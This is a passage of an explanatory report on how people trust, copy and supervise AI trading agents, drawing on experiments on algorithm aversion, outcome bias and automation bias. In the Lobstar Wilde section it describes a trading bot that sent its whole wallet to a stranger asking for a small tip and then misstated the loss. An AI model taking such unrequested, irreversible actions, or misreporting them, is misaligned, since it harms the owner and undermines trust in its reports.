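Copying individual traders is more dangerous, because top-ranked traders have often taken the most risk. On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, users can set aside money to copy another user's trades automatically. Apesteguia and colleagues (2020) built a small version of such a platform in a laboratory.

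In that experiment, 176 students chose among four assets and decided when to sell. In each of up to 40 periods, the riskiest asset normally either rose 10% or fell 3%, but it also had a 4% chance of crashing permanently to half its starting price. Anyone who held it for all 40 periods had an 80% chance of a crash. The students knew all this and could simulate the assets as often as they liked.

After one round of investing, some students played again. Others first saw a ranking of 80 earlier participants, with what each had chosen and earned. A third group saw the ranking and could press a button beside any name to receive whatever that person earned in the next round.

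| What students saw | Students | Chose the riskiest asset | Average number of periods they held it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | 80 | 32% | 10.8 |
| Ranking | 48 | 48% | 20.6 |
| Ranking and copy button | 48 | 65% | 21.5 |

The 65% includes students who copied somebody who had held the riskiest asset, while the holding-time figure excludes them. The button's added effect, from 48% to 65%, could be due to chance in groups this small, but the difference between 32% and 65% almost certainly isn't. In a lottery choice at the start, only 3 of the 176 students had shown enough appetite for risk for this asset to suit them.

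The holding times are the closest thing here to evidence about loosened limits. Students who had seen the ranking kept the dangerous asset about twice as long, and so accepted roughly twice as many chances of a crash. Seeing large profits at the top of a list was enough to make them hold longer, even though there was no skill to discover, since the asset's price moved at random and they knew the odds.

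Seventeen students used the copy button, and 12 of them copied the top earner. Students who had made cautious lottery choices were more likely to copy, perhaps because they were unsure of their own judgment. But 17 people are too few to be confident about who copies. The top earner happened to switch to a much safer asset in the next round and did well. The copiers ended up with the highest average earnings, which would have taught them that copying works.

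On real platforms, the money is even more concentrated. In May 2018, only about 1.25% of eToro's ranked traders had anyone copying them, and the top 5% of those accounted for 93% of all copying. Outside finance, Powdthavee and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues (2014) found players of a Chinese lottery paying commission to copy the number choices of earlier winners. Lottery winners have no skill to copy either, so the laboratory setting probably doesn't fully explain the students' behavior.

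### When experience teaches the right lesson

Experience with a good algorithm is one of the few things that reliably gets people to use it, so they shouldn't ignore that experience.

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 143 German students to predict in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. The students earned 50 cents for each correct prediction. They could delegate any prediction to an algorithm, which they knew was right 70% of the time. Students who relied on their intuition could expect to be right about half the time, so each prediction they didn't delegate cost them an average of 10 cents.

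In the first five rounds, students used the algorithm for 25% of predictions. The share rose to 42% in the next five rounds and reached 51% in the last five. Most of the increase came in the first half of the experiment, and use then leveled off.

The researchers had told the students the algorithm's success rate at the start and checked that they understood it, so the students seem to have learned how poor their own guesses were. After each round, they saw what they had earned and what they would have earned by always delegating. Filiz and colleagues didn't run a group without this feedback, so familiarity or fatigue could explain some of the increase.

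These students and the coin bettors may have learned from experience by much the same mental process, but only the students reached a true conclusion. The difference lies in how quickly results can reveal skill. Someone who hasn't heard the success rate might think there is a 10% chance that an algorithm is right 70% of the time and a 90% chance that it is only guessing. If it gets 70% of its predictions right, about 27 rounds are enough to raise that 10% to 50%. The same change took about 37 years for the skilled trading agent in the earlier example.

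Forty quick rounds with an algorithm that has a large advantage are therefore worth learning from, and shopping agents can offer similar experience. Forty days with a trading agent are much closer to the coin flips, though they may feel just as instructive. A brokerage statement also doesn't show what the user would have earned without the agent, and that comparison was probably the most useful part of the students' feedback.

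### How publicity picks the winners

Many people form an opinion of AI traders before using one, and they mostly see news about winners. In the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, the American research firm Nof1 gives AI models real money to trade without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a review of two seasons, describes the contest's purpose as observing how models behave with real money at stake, rather than promoting trading tools.

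Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for 17 days in October and November 2025, in the first season of its trading tournament. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
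| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six models turned $60,000 into about $42,300, a loss of 30%. ForkLog's headline fairly reflects that loss, while Jiemian's, *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, emphasizes the winner. Both are accurate, but a reader who remembers only Jiemian's headline knows of an AI that made 22% in 17 days.

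Some model had to come first, and it isn't surprising that the winner made a profit. If each of six models independently had a one-in-three chance of making money, at least one would profit in 91% of contests. All six models are now well out of date, so the results are of little use for choosing an agent today.

The leaderboard was also a poor guide during the contest. A snapshot in Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* shows DeepSeek in first place with a gain of 46%. Someone who started copying its trades then and continued to the end would have lost about 28%, even though DeepSeek finished the season in profit.

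More contests will produce more winners. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a live currency-trading contest in Hong Kong among agents built on at least ten families of models. With that many agents competing, one is more likely to get a spectacular result by luck.

Contests publish losing results as well as winning ones, but on social media anyone can post a gain and leave out the losses, or make up the gain. Rallies' *AI Trading Bots Deliver 7% Return Over 30 Days, Heighten Robinhood Rivalry* mentions a post, viewed 4.7 million times, claiming that an AI trading agent had gained 5,860% in two days, enough to turn $1,000 into almost $60,000. The claim was later debunked, but it is unclear how many viewers had believed it or how many learned that it was false.

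The Rallies headline has a milder version of the same problem. Its 7% comes from one software engineer's bot trading a simulated $100,000. The bot beat the S&P 500, which rose 4.5% over the same 30 days, but it had a drawdown of up to 22%. Someone who had put $5,000 into that bot because of the headline could have been down about $1,100 during the month, with no way of knowing that it would end in profit.

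## How trust changes after a sudden loss

Many researchers would expect a customer to give up on a bot sooner than on a human manager after the same 22% drawdown. Most of the evidence for this comes from forecasting tasks, and the studies closest to investing don't confirm it. They suggest instead that people judge an investment decision by its result, even when they can see whether the decision was sound.

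### Abandoning a better forecaster

The idea that people forgive algorithms less readily than they forgive humans comes mainly from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read past students' applications and forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information.

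Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw the model's 15 forecasts and the results, some did both, and some had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for 10 more forecasts, at $1 for each one within 5 percentiles of the true result. People who had seen the model's forecasts, and therefore its errors, chose it much less often than those who had not, even if they had just seen it outperform them.

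The other experiments varied the task, the pay and the human forecaster. In two of them, people ranked American states by number of air passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. In the last experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so nobody had their own forecasts to defend.

| Experiment | People | Alternative to the model | Human's extra error in practice | Drop in share choosing the model |
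|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 361 | Oneself | 15% | 40 points |
| Students, three pay schemes | 206 | Oneself | 29% | No comparison group |
| Air passengers | 410 | Oneself | 97% | 13 points |
| Air passengers, repeat | 1,036 | Oneself | 90% | 15 points |
| Students, another's forecasts | 354 | Another participant | 15% | 24 points |

The last column compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model, using rough estimates from the published test statistics. The model lost the most support where its lead was small. In the first air-passenger experiment, the drop among people who had seen the model do better wasn't statistically significant. A big enough lead therefore seems to protect an algorithm somewhat from losing support. A trading agent's lead over a human, if it has one, is far too small to detect in a few months.

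People were more forgiving of human forecasters than of the model, and most forgiving of themselves. In the first experiment, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in it by 0.55 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own forecasts lowered people's confidence in themselves by 0.23. When the human was another participant, the drops were much closer, at 0.44 for the model and 0.32 for the human. Someone who compares an agent with their own stock picking may therefore abandon it sooner than someone who compares it with a fund manager.

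### Better beliefs and worse choices

People who lose confidence in an algorithm may be judging it more accurately. In the first experiment, people without practice thought the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but the true rate was about 18%. People who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own estimated 37%, which was closer but still far too high. They also overrated themselves, expecting to come that close 32% of the time when participants' true rate was about 14%.

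These people thought the model beat them by 5 percentage points, close to the true gap of 4. Yet most people who had seen the model perform still bet on the human. Their reliance got worse even though their trust had become more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues asked about beliefs after the choice, so people may have adjusted their answers to justify it. But people who had chosen their own forecasts would presumably justify the choice by rating themselves higher, so their true estimate of the model's lead would be even larger.

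Unrealistic standards are one likely reason trust falls after a loss. In the larger air-passenger experiment, people who hadn't seen the model perform expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. In a later study that Chicago Booth summarizes, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with their own forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. They were comparing the algorithm with their goal rather than with their own forecasts. A user who wants 2% a month and sees an agent lose 1% could make the same mistake by firing it without asking what they would have earned alone.

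### Uncertainty and the appeal of a long shot

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 people on a preference for forecasters who might be perfect. People were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. This preference would matter a lot in investing, because nobody can forecast markets well.

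Their explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. To see how this can favor a worse forecaster, suppose that the badness people feel is the square root of the error:

- An algorithm always misses by 4. Its average error is 4, and its average badness is √4 = 2.
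- A human is exactly right half the time and misses by 10 the other half. The average error is 5, but the average badness is (0 + √10)/2 = 1.6.

People who feel this way will pick the human, even though the human's errors are larger on average. In an easier task, the best algorithm would always be exactly right, so no human could be more appealing than the algorithm.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to others with the same average performance and expected earnings. As the researchers made the task less predictable, participants became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognized that the algorithm did better on average.

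*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* reports a representative survey that offers some evidence against the theory. Respondents said how many errors they would accept from algorithms and from human experts. In some areas, such as rejecting suitable job applicants, they would accept fewer from algorithms, but their answers showed no sign of diminishing sensitivity. They were judging what would be acceptable in society rather than choosing a forecaster for pay, so both results may be right.

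The theory also fits robo-advisers better than AI agents. A robo-adviser that tracks the market has almost no chance of a spectacular result, but an agent with discretion over trades could produce one. People who like forecasters with a chance of brilliance might therefore forgive such an agent for large losses, which would make over-trust the bigger danger. The analogy with forecasting isn't exact, though, because a return, unlike a perfect forecast, can always be better.

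### The same question in a simulated market

Germann and Merkle tested how people react to errors in investing rather than forecasting. They divided 114 participants, mainly students in Mannheim, into 12 sessions. In each session, the person who scored highest on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager, and the rest were investors. The investors chose ten times whether the manager or an algorithm would make their next six investment decisions.

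Each decision was between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid either €5 or €1. In a good block of six decisions, the stock had a 70% chance of paying €5, and in a bad block it had a 30% chance. Nobody knew which kind of block they were in, so the manager and the algorithm had to infer it from the payoffs. The algorithm used Bayes' rule. If the stock's first payoff was €5, it reasoned as follows:

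1. The probability that the block is good rises from 50% to 70%.
2. The probability that the next payoff is also €5 is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.
3. The stock's expected payoff is 0.58 × 5 + 0.42 × 1 = €3.32, which is more than the bond pays, so it buys the stock.

This is the right decision, and 42% of the time it looks like a mistake because the stock pays only €1.

When the algorithm and the managers charged the same fee, 56% of investors started with the algorithm. The share fell to 44% in the fourth and fifth blocks, then rose to 63% in the last two. By then the evidence favored the algorithm, which earned an average of €0.58 (about 3%) more per block than the managers.

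Investors reacted to the algorithm's results about as strongly as to the manager's, and its errors did not make them quicker to leave. They may have judged the algorithm somewhat harshly, since their choices responded 20% to 60% more strongly when it was behind than when it was ahead, but this difference could be due to chance. With only about 100 investors, the sample was too small to rule out a modest tendency to punish algorithms more.

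It found much clearer evidence of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result rather than by whether it was sound when made. Germann and Merkle divided each payoff into skill (the decision's expected payoff, given the evidence at the time) and luck (the rest). In the example above, buying was a sound decision worth €3.32 on average, so a payoff of €1 includes €2.32 of bad luck. Investors saw every decision and payoff, so they had what they needed to judge skill, but luck influenced their choices and skill had no detectable effect.

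Investors switched about twice as often as someone applying Bayes' rule would have. When the manager and the algorithm earned different amounts in a block, luck was the main cause 65% of the time. This helps explain why investors took so long to move to the better performer.

### Why the experiments disagree

The investors in Mannheim knew the odds, so they knew that even a perfect strategy would often lose. The business school forecasters had no such warning, and many expected far more accuracy than was possible. If people leave because they expected too much, telling them the odds should prevent much of the reaction.

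The length of the experiments may also matter. Dietvorst and colleagues asked for one choice after 10 or 15 practice forecasts, while Germann and Merkle asked for ten choices and showed the running totals for both competitors before each new choice. If Germann and Merkle had stopped after the fifth block, they would have reported a fall of 12 percentage points, about as large as the drops in the air-passenger experiments. That fall represents only about a dozen investors, so it could be noise, or it could be a real reaction to errors that wore off as the evidence built up.

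People should also be less averse to an algorithm when the alternative is another person rather than themselves. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the last experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants that choice and still found a drop. The size of the algorithm's lead can't explain the conflict either, because the lead was much smaller in Mannheim.

Customers of AI agents resemble both groups. Like the Mannheim investors, they decide repeatedly and know that markets are uncertain. But nobody tells them the odds, and their app doesn't show what a human manager would have earned over the same weeks.

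Studies of more recent AI don't settle the question. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,176 people, in which participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional. Seeing interim investment results weakened this preference, apparently because the results distracted people from the quality of the recommendations. This may be outcome bias again, and doesn't necessarily mean that people hold AI to a harsher standard.

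A survey by the law professor Nizan Geslevich Packin found that people who imagined taking an algorithm's advice were more confident in it than people who imagined taking a human expert's. Wealth Professional's *Investors may be more partial to having machines manage their portfolios* reports that participants still preferred the algorithm after learning that the investment had disappointed. CXO Advisory, apparently reviewing the same survey, cautions that online survey workers may not resemble investors and that their answers may not match their behavior. Imagined losses are also easier to forgive than real ones.

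Two registered trials were designed to go further, although the registry listed no results for either in the first half of 2026. In *Investor Confidence in Robo Advice*, Birk and Laudi (2024) planned to give at least 100 people equivalent stock recommendations from real bank advisers or from an algorithm. Participants would watch the stock rise 6% or fall 5% in each of ten periods and repeatedly estimate its chance of rising, so the researchers could compare these estimates with Bayes' rule. The researchers would also ask participants how much price history the adviser had seen, to separate opinions of the adviser from opinions of the stock. Some participants could then switch advisers.

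In *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, Webb (2026) planned to ask 600 Australians to choose credit cards, with feedback and advice labeled as coming from a bank or an AI. The trial is meant to test whether a bank's reputation limits the loss of confidence in its advice after an error. But participants who receive negative feedback learn that they could have saved $31 by choosing differently, so the error is their own. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how people forgive an adviser.

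### Lenders who could switch the algorithm off

Better evidence about real money comes from a Chinese peer-to-peer lending company, which lets individuals lend directly to borrowers. In April 2015 it launched a free robo-adviser that estimated each loan's risk of default and invested lenders' money in loans that suited their appetite for risk. Lenders could turn it on or off at any time, and could also pick loans by hand. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, analyzed the records of 4,374 lenders from January 2015 to June 2016.

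To study reactions to losses, Ge and colleagues followed 2,101 of these lenders month by month and measured the share of new loans that each made through the robo-adviser. A doubling of defaults on the robo-adviser's loans was followed by a fall of about 1 percentage point in this share (a coefficient of −0.014 on the logarithm of the number of defaults). A doubling of defaults on loans the lender had picked was followed by a rise of about 1.8 points (0.026). Ge and colleagues write that a 1% increase in robo defaults lowers use by 1.4%, which overstates the effect about a hundredfold.

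Lenders reacted to the algorithm's losses, but only slightly, and no more sharply than to their own. The difference between the two coefficients could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that people forgive algorithms less, but lenders who had already abandoned the robo-adviser for good may add little to a month-by-month comparison.

Lenders responded to the number of defaults but showed no detectable response to the rate of return. That is a poor way to judge lending, because someone who focuses on defaults can conclude that an algorithm is failing when it is earning a good return. Suppose someone makes 100 one-year loans of 100 yuan at 16% interest, and three borrowers repay nothing. The lender loses 300 yuan of principal but collects about 1,550 yuan of interest from the others, a return of about 12.5%.

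The effect of defaults also seemed to fade quickly. When Ge and colleagues included defaults from each of the two previous months, the coefficient was −0.017 for the latest month and −0.003 for the month before. The first is only weakly significant, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that the older month mattered less. But the pattern fits the Mannheim experiment, in which recent results counted most.

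Lenders whose use of the robo-adviser varied more earned less. The paper's text and table give different figures for how much less, apparently because one of them swaps the effects for the two measures of variation, 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a month. Ge and colleagues suggest that lenders would do better to leave the robo-adviser on. This is doubtful, because a run of defaults both lowers a lender's return and prompts them to change their settings, so low returns may cause the changes. Lenders who relied more on the robo-adviser also earned less in the same regressions, which is hard to reconcile with advice to leave it on.

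Past losses also affected who tried the robo-adviser. Among nearly 1,000 lenders who were active both before and after the launch, those with twice as many earlier defaults had about 30% lower odds of adopting it within the first month. Ge and colleagues think these lenders had come to see the whole market as risky. If so, they blamed the platform, or lending in general, more than their own choice of loans.

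### Who gets the blame

Investors often sell shares that have risen and hold on to shares that have fallen, a habit known as the disposition effect. *Looking for Someone to Blame* (Chang, Solomon and Westerfield, 2016) found in brokerage records that this habit reverses when investors delegate. They kept losing stocks but were quick to sell losing mutual funds.

Chang and colleagues explain why investors tend to keep losing stocks but sell losing funds by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of facing evidence that conflicts with one's view of oneself. Selling a losing stock means admitting that buying it was a mistake. An investor in a losing fund can blame the manager instead, and selling the fund is a way of firing the manager. When Chang and colleagues made the manager's role more prominent in an experiment, participants became more inclined to sell losing funds.

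An agent that trades at its own discretion resembles a fund manager, so this theory predicts that users will drop it quickly after a loss. They should be slower to drop an agent that follows rules they wrote, because the loss would then be their own mistake. Both reactions could be wrong, since a user might drop a sound agent after an unlucky month and keep running a bad rule for a year. Nobody appears to have tested these predictions on AI agents.

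Whom users blame for a loss could also affect what they learn from it. Someone who told an agent to "go for high growth" and then lost 20% in a falling market can blame the model, move the money to another agent, and give it the same instruction. They will probably lose just as much the next time the market falls.

### Bad luck, bad strategy and malfunction

Suppose an account with $5,000 loses $1,000 in a month. The balance is the same whatever the cause, but the right response isn't.

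If the user asked for growth stocks that normally move 1.5 times as much as the market, and the market fell 12%, the risk the user chose accounts for 18 of the 20 percentage points lost. The user might still reduce the stake after learning how volatile the portfolio is, as the earlier calculations showed, but has little reason to think less of the agent.

If the market was flat and the agent had put 40% of the money into one company whose shares then halved, the strategy is at fault. The concentration was visible in the trade log before the loss, and it would have been just as unwise if the shares had doubled. The instruction may have allowed the purchase, so changing it may be enough to fix the problem.

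If the user capped each trade at $200 but the log shows an order for $2,000, the agent or the software around it has malfunctioned. The user should stop it at once, even if the order made money, because the next one could be larger.

A widely reported accident from February 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish the cause of a loss. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde that tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X but sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) values the transfer at $441,788, and the bot's owner, Nik Pash, put it at roughly $450,000.

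The bot had sent about 52 million units, some 5% of the total supply, of a token that strangers had created in its name days earlier. They were worth $450,000 on paper, but selling so much of a thinly traded token would normally push its price down, so nobody could have counted on receiving that amount. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000.

The explanations differ too. Finder presents the accident as a case of a system misreading a plain-language instruction, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) likewise attributes it to a misread request. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, gives a more detailed account:

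1. The token's creator gave the bot 5% of the supply. The bot learned of this during a long session but never saved it to a file.
2. The session crashed because the name of a software tool exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash had to start a new one.
3. He told the bot to read its old conversations. From these it picked up its habit of sending tokens to people who begged for money, but not what its wallet held.
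4. A stranger asked for about $320. The bot bought roughly $300 of tokens, checked its balance afterwards and treated everything in the wallet as the new purchase.
5. It sent all of it.

Pash's account is the best available because he had access to the system and its logs, but he also had an interest in presenting the accident as an engineering problem. If he is right, the bot interpreted the request well enough but had the wrong balance for its wallet, so checking the balance before the purchase would have helped and clearer instructions would not.

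He first suspected that somebody had tricked the bot, and he could rule that out only because he knew how it worked. An ordinary customer probably couldn't have ruled it out. Finder notes that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did, which should help. The customer still may not recover the money, because the disclosures of all five platforms Finder reviewed say that customers bear the risk of investment decisions.

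The accident also shows how outcome bias could hide a malfunction. Publicity about the mistake set off heavy trading in the token, and the bot earned a fee on every trade. By the end of the day its wallet held over $300,000, compared with the $50,000 Pash had put in three days before. Someone who checked only the balance would have thought the agent was doing extremely well.

### Repairing trust

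*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) tested whether explanations can restore trust after an AI adviser makes an error. In the experiment, 294 people received three rounds of simulated financial advice, which varied in whether it was accurate and whether an explanation followed an error. One error accounted for about 14% of the variation in trust, which would be a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Explanations restored trust, in some cases to above its starting level. People with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation.

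Han and Ko interpret the drop in trust as a sign that people are especially sensitive to AI errors. But their experiment compared wrong advice with accurate advice, not an algorithm's error with a human's, so a human adviser's mistake might have reduced trust as much. Participants also had no savings at stake and rated their trust within a short exercise, whereas the Vanguard records suggest that few real clients leave after one losing month.

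When users trust an agent more after an error than they did before it, their trust may be miscalibrated. An explanation of the error can justify the increase if it shows that the agent is better than they thought. If the explanation only sounds competent, it produces over-trust, and a bad agent can give a fluent explanation as easily as a good agent can. A more useful experiment would give the same kind of explanation for a sound adviser and an unsound one, and test whether people came to trust the sound adviser more.

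A good explanation depends on the cause of the loss. After bad luck, users need a comparison that their balance doesn't show, such as how far the market fell and how much of the loss that accounts for. After a malfunction, they need to know what failed and what has changed. The explanation should come from the trade log rather than from the agent, whose account may be wrong. For example, the agent Lobstar Wilde's estimate of its loss was barely more than half of its owner's estimate.

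An apology may be pleasant to read, but it gives no evidence about future performance, and software can produce one easily. Research on trust between people, which Han and Ko draw on, separates failures of competence from failures of integrity. After a failure of competence, it helps to explain the cause and show an understanding of how to correct it. Failures of integrity call for a different approach. An agent that ignored a clear limit may look dishonest to its user even if the cause was a software fault, so an explanation written for a poor forecast could easily fail to address that user's concern.

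Evidence of learning might work better, because many people doubt that algorithms learn. Participants in a study by Dietvorst and colleagues rated the human clearly better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Germann and Merkle's participants, however, surveyed some years later, thought algorithms slightly better than human managers at adapting. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that people might expect more near-perfect forecasts from an algorithm that learns than from one that doesn't, even if their records are identical, though he hadn't tested this. Giving people some control can also help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts were more tolerant of its errors.

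Users can't safely assume that today's agents learn from their mistakes. A language model doesn't normally change after a bad trade. Someone has to correct the software, or the lesson has to be saved in a file or instruction that the agent will read next time. When its session crashed, Pash's bot lost even the facts it had already seen. After a malfunction, a user can ask what has changed and then repeat the failed task with only a few dollars in the account.

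## Why users follow an agent without checking it

The Lobstar Wilde accident came to light because the loss was huge and public. Most of an agent's errors are much smaller, and the user finds them only by checking. One reason people don't check is automation bias, the tendency to go along with a system's output. Another is complacency, aviation researchers' term for monitoring a system too little because it usually works. But checking takes time, so a user who skips a check hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

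### Errors of omission and commission

Suppose a user asks an agent to warn them if a fund falls 10%. The fund falls 12%, but the agent sends no warning and the user never checks the price. The user has made an error of omission by missing a problem that the agent failed to report. If the agent instead proposes selling because of a fall that never happened, the user makes an error of commission by approving the sale without checking the price.

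In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. These events happened 100 times in all.

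Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. Students followed the aid's six wrong instructions 65% of the time, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with 84 for those without it.

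The students with the aid underestimated it. It announced 94% of events, but on average they thought it announced 81%. They still over-relied on it, so a broker that asks customers how reliable they think their agent is could easily miss the problem. Responsibility seemed to matter more. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of about 0.66), though they answered that question afterwards and may have been explaining their own behavior.

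The students had ten seconds to respond to a gauge while also steering with one hand. An investor can review yesterday's trades at leisure, which should make errors easier to catch. But the students had nothing to do for an hour except the experiment, while most people who delegate to an agent are busy with other things.

### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. It arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one, because people attend to whatever won't get done otherwise. It affects both experts and novices, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, so they treat the two as overlapping problems.

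If people check an agent less when other tasks compete for their attention, those who delegate because they are busy are in the worst position to supervise. Someone who hands the grocery shopping to an agent will fill the free half hour with work or children, which then compete with reading the order. The same person might spot an odd purchase at once if they had nothing else to do.

Skitka tested some obvious remedies on another 144 students, who used the same kind of aid alone or in pairs. Having a partner made no detectable difference to either kind of error, although the partner also had multiplication problems to solve. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions also made no detectable difference.

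Training helped a little. Students who had learned that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those who had learned that they must check it followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A final group also heard about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them, and followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid failed to announce them.

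Omissions are harder to prevent, probably because a missing alert gives users no reason to look, whereas a wrong instruction at least draws their attention to something they could check. Approval screens don't catch omissions either, because users can't review a trade that the agent failed to propose.

Experience doesn't seem to be enough either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots of computerized aircraft through simulated flights with similar traps. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

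When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember seeing evidence that had not been there. A customer who says "I did check that order" could also be sincerely mistaken.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays off when the agent has made an error, the user catches it, and the user can still prevent some of the loss. Its average value is therefore

chance of error × avoidable loss × chance of catching it.

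Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of orders wrong, a check catches 60% of those errors, and catching one saves the user $400. Checking an order is then worth an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $400 = $1.20. If the agent gets only 0.1% of orders wrong, a check is worth $0.24.

If a check takes one minute and the user values their time at $20 an hour, it costs about 33 cents. The check breaks even at an error rate of 0.33/(400 × 0.6), or about 0.14%, so it is worth making at the higher error rate but not at the lower one. A user who checks every order in the first month and few two years later may be behaving sensibly.

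But users have to estimate these numbers, and the error rate takes a long time to learn. Suppose a user starts with an estimate of 0.5%, held as firmly as if they had seen one error in 200 orders. In the beta-distribution model described earlier, with each order counting once, n orders without an error lower the estimate to 1/(200 + n). The estimate reaches the break-even rate after about 520 such orders. At three orders a week, that takes more than three years, and most people would probably relax their checking much sooner.

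Rare large losses are just as easy to misjudge. Suppose 19 out of 20 errors cost $40 and the other costs $5,000. The average error costs $288, so at an error rate of 0.5% a check is worth about 86 cents. But someone who has seen only the $40 errors will probably expect every error to cost that much. They will value a check at 12 cents and stop checking when they shouldn't.

The chance of catching an error depends on what the user checks. An agent's summary of an order may repeat the mistake, so reading it might catch only 10% of errors. In the original example, that check would be worth 20 cents, less than the value of the minute it takes. Comparing the order itself with the user's instruction takes about as long and should catch far more errors.

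The formula also gives users a reason to check selectively. With a 0.5% error rate and checks that catch 60% of errors, a 33-cent check is worthwhile when the avoidable loss exceeds about $110. A user could let the agent buy detergent unsupervised and still check every laptop order.

### Following wrong answers from a chatbot

Unlike cockpit aids, which give short, fixed messages, today's agents write fluent explanations, which could make their errors easier to spot or more convincing. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in three experiments with 1,372 people. They call the result "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own without examining it.

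Participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation in both cases.

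People opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The chatbot did less harm than the 79.8% figure suggests. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone answered incorrectly more than half the time. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 53% of cases in which people opened the chatbot, it lowered accuracy in those cases by about 27 points. So people would have answered correctly without the chatbot in roughly a third of the cases where they followed a wrong answer, and would probably have been wrong anyway in the rest.

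With right and wrong advice weighted equally, people with access to the chatbot solved 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those working alone. Participants had no reason to suspect that somebody had rigged the chatbot. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system can be the best choice when it performs better than the person.

People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, against 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Higher confidence makes checking seem less necessary, so simply having an agent could make people less likely to check its work.

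People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following the wrong answers. People who did well on a short intelligence test were much less likely to follow them. Time pressure made little difference. In the second experiment, people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for people with no time limit.

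### What money and feedback changed

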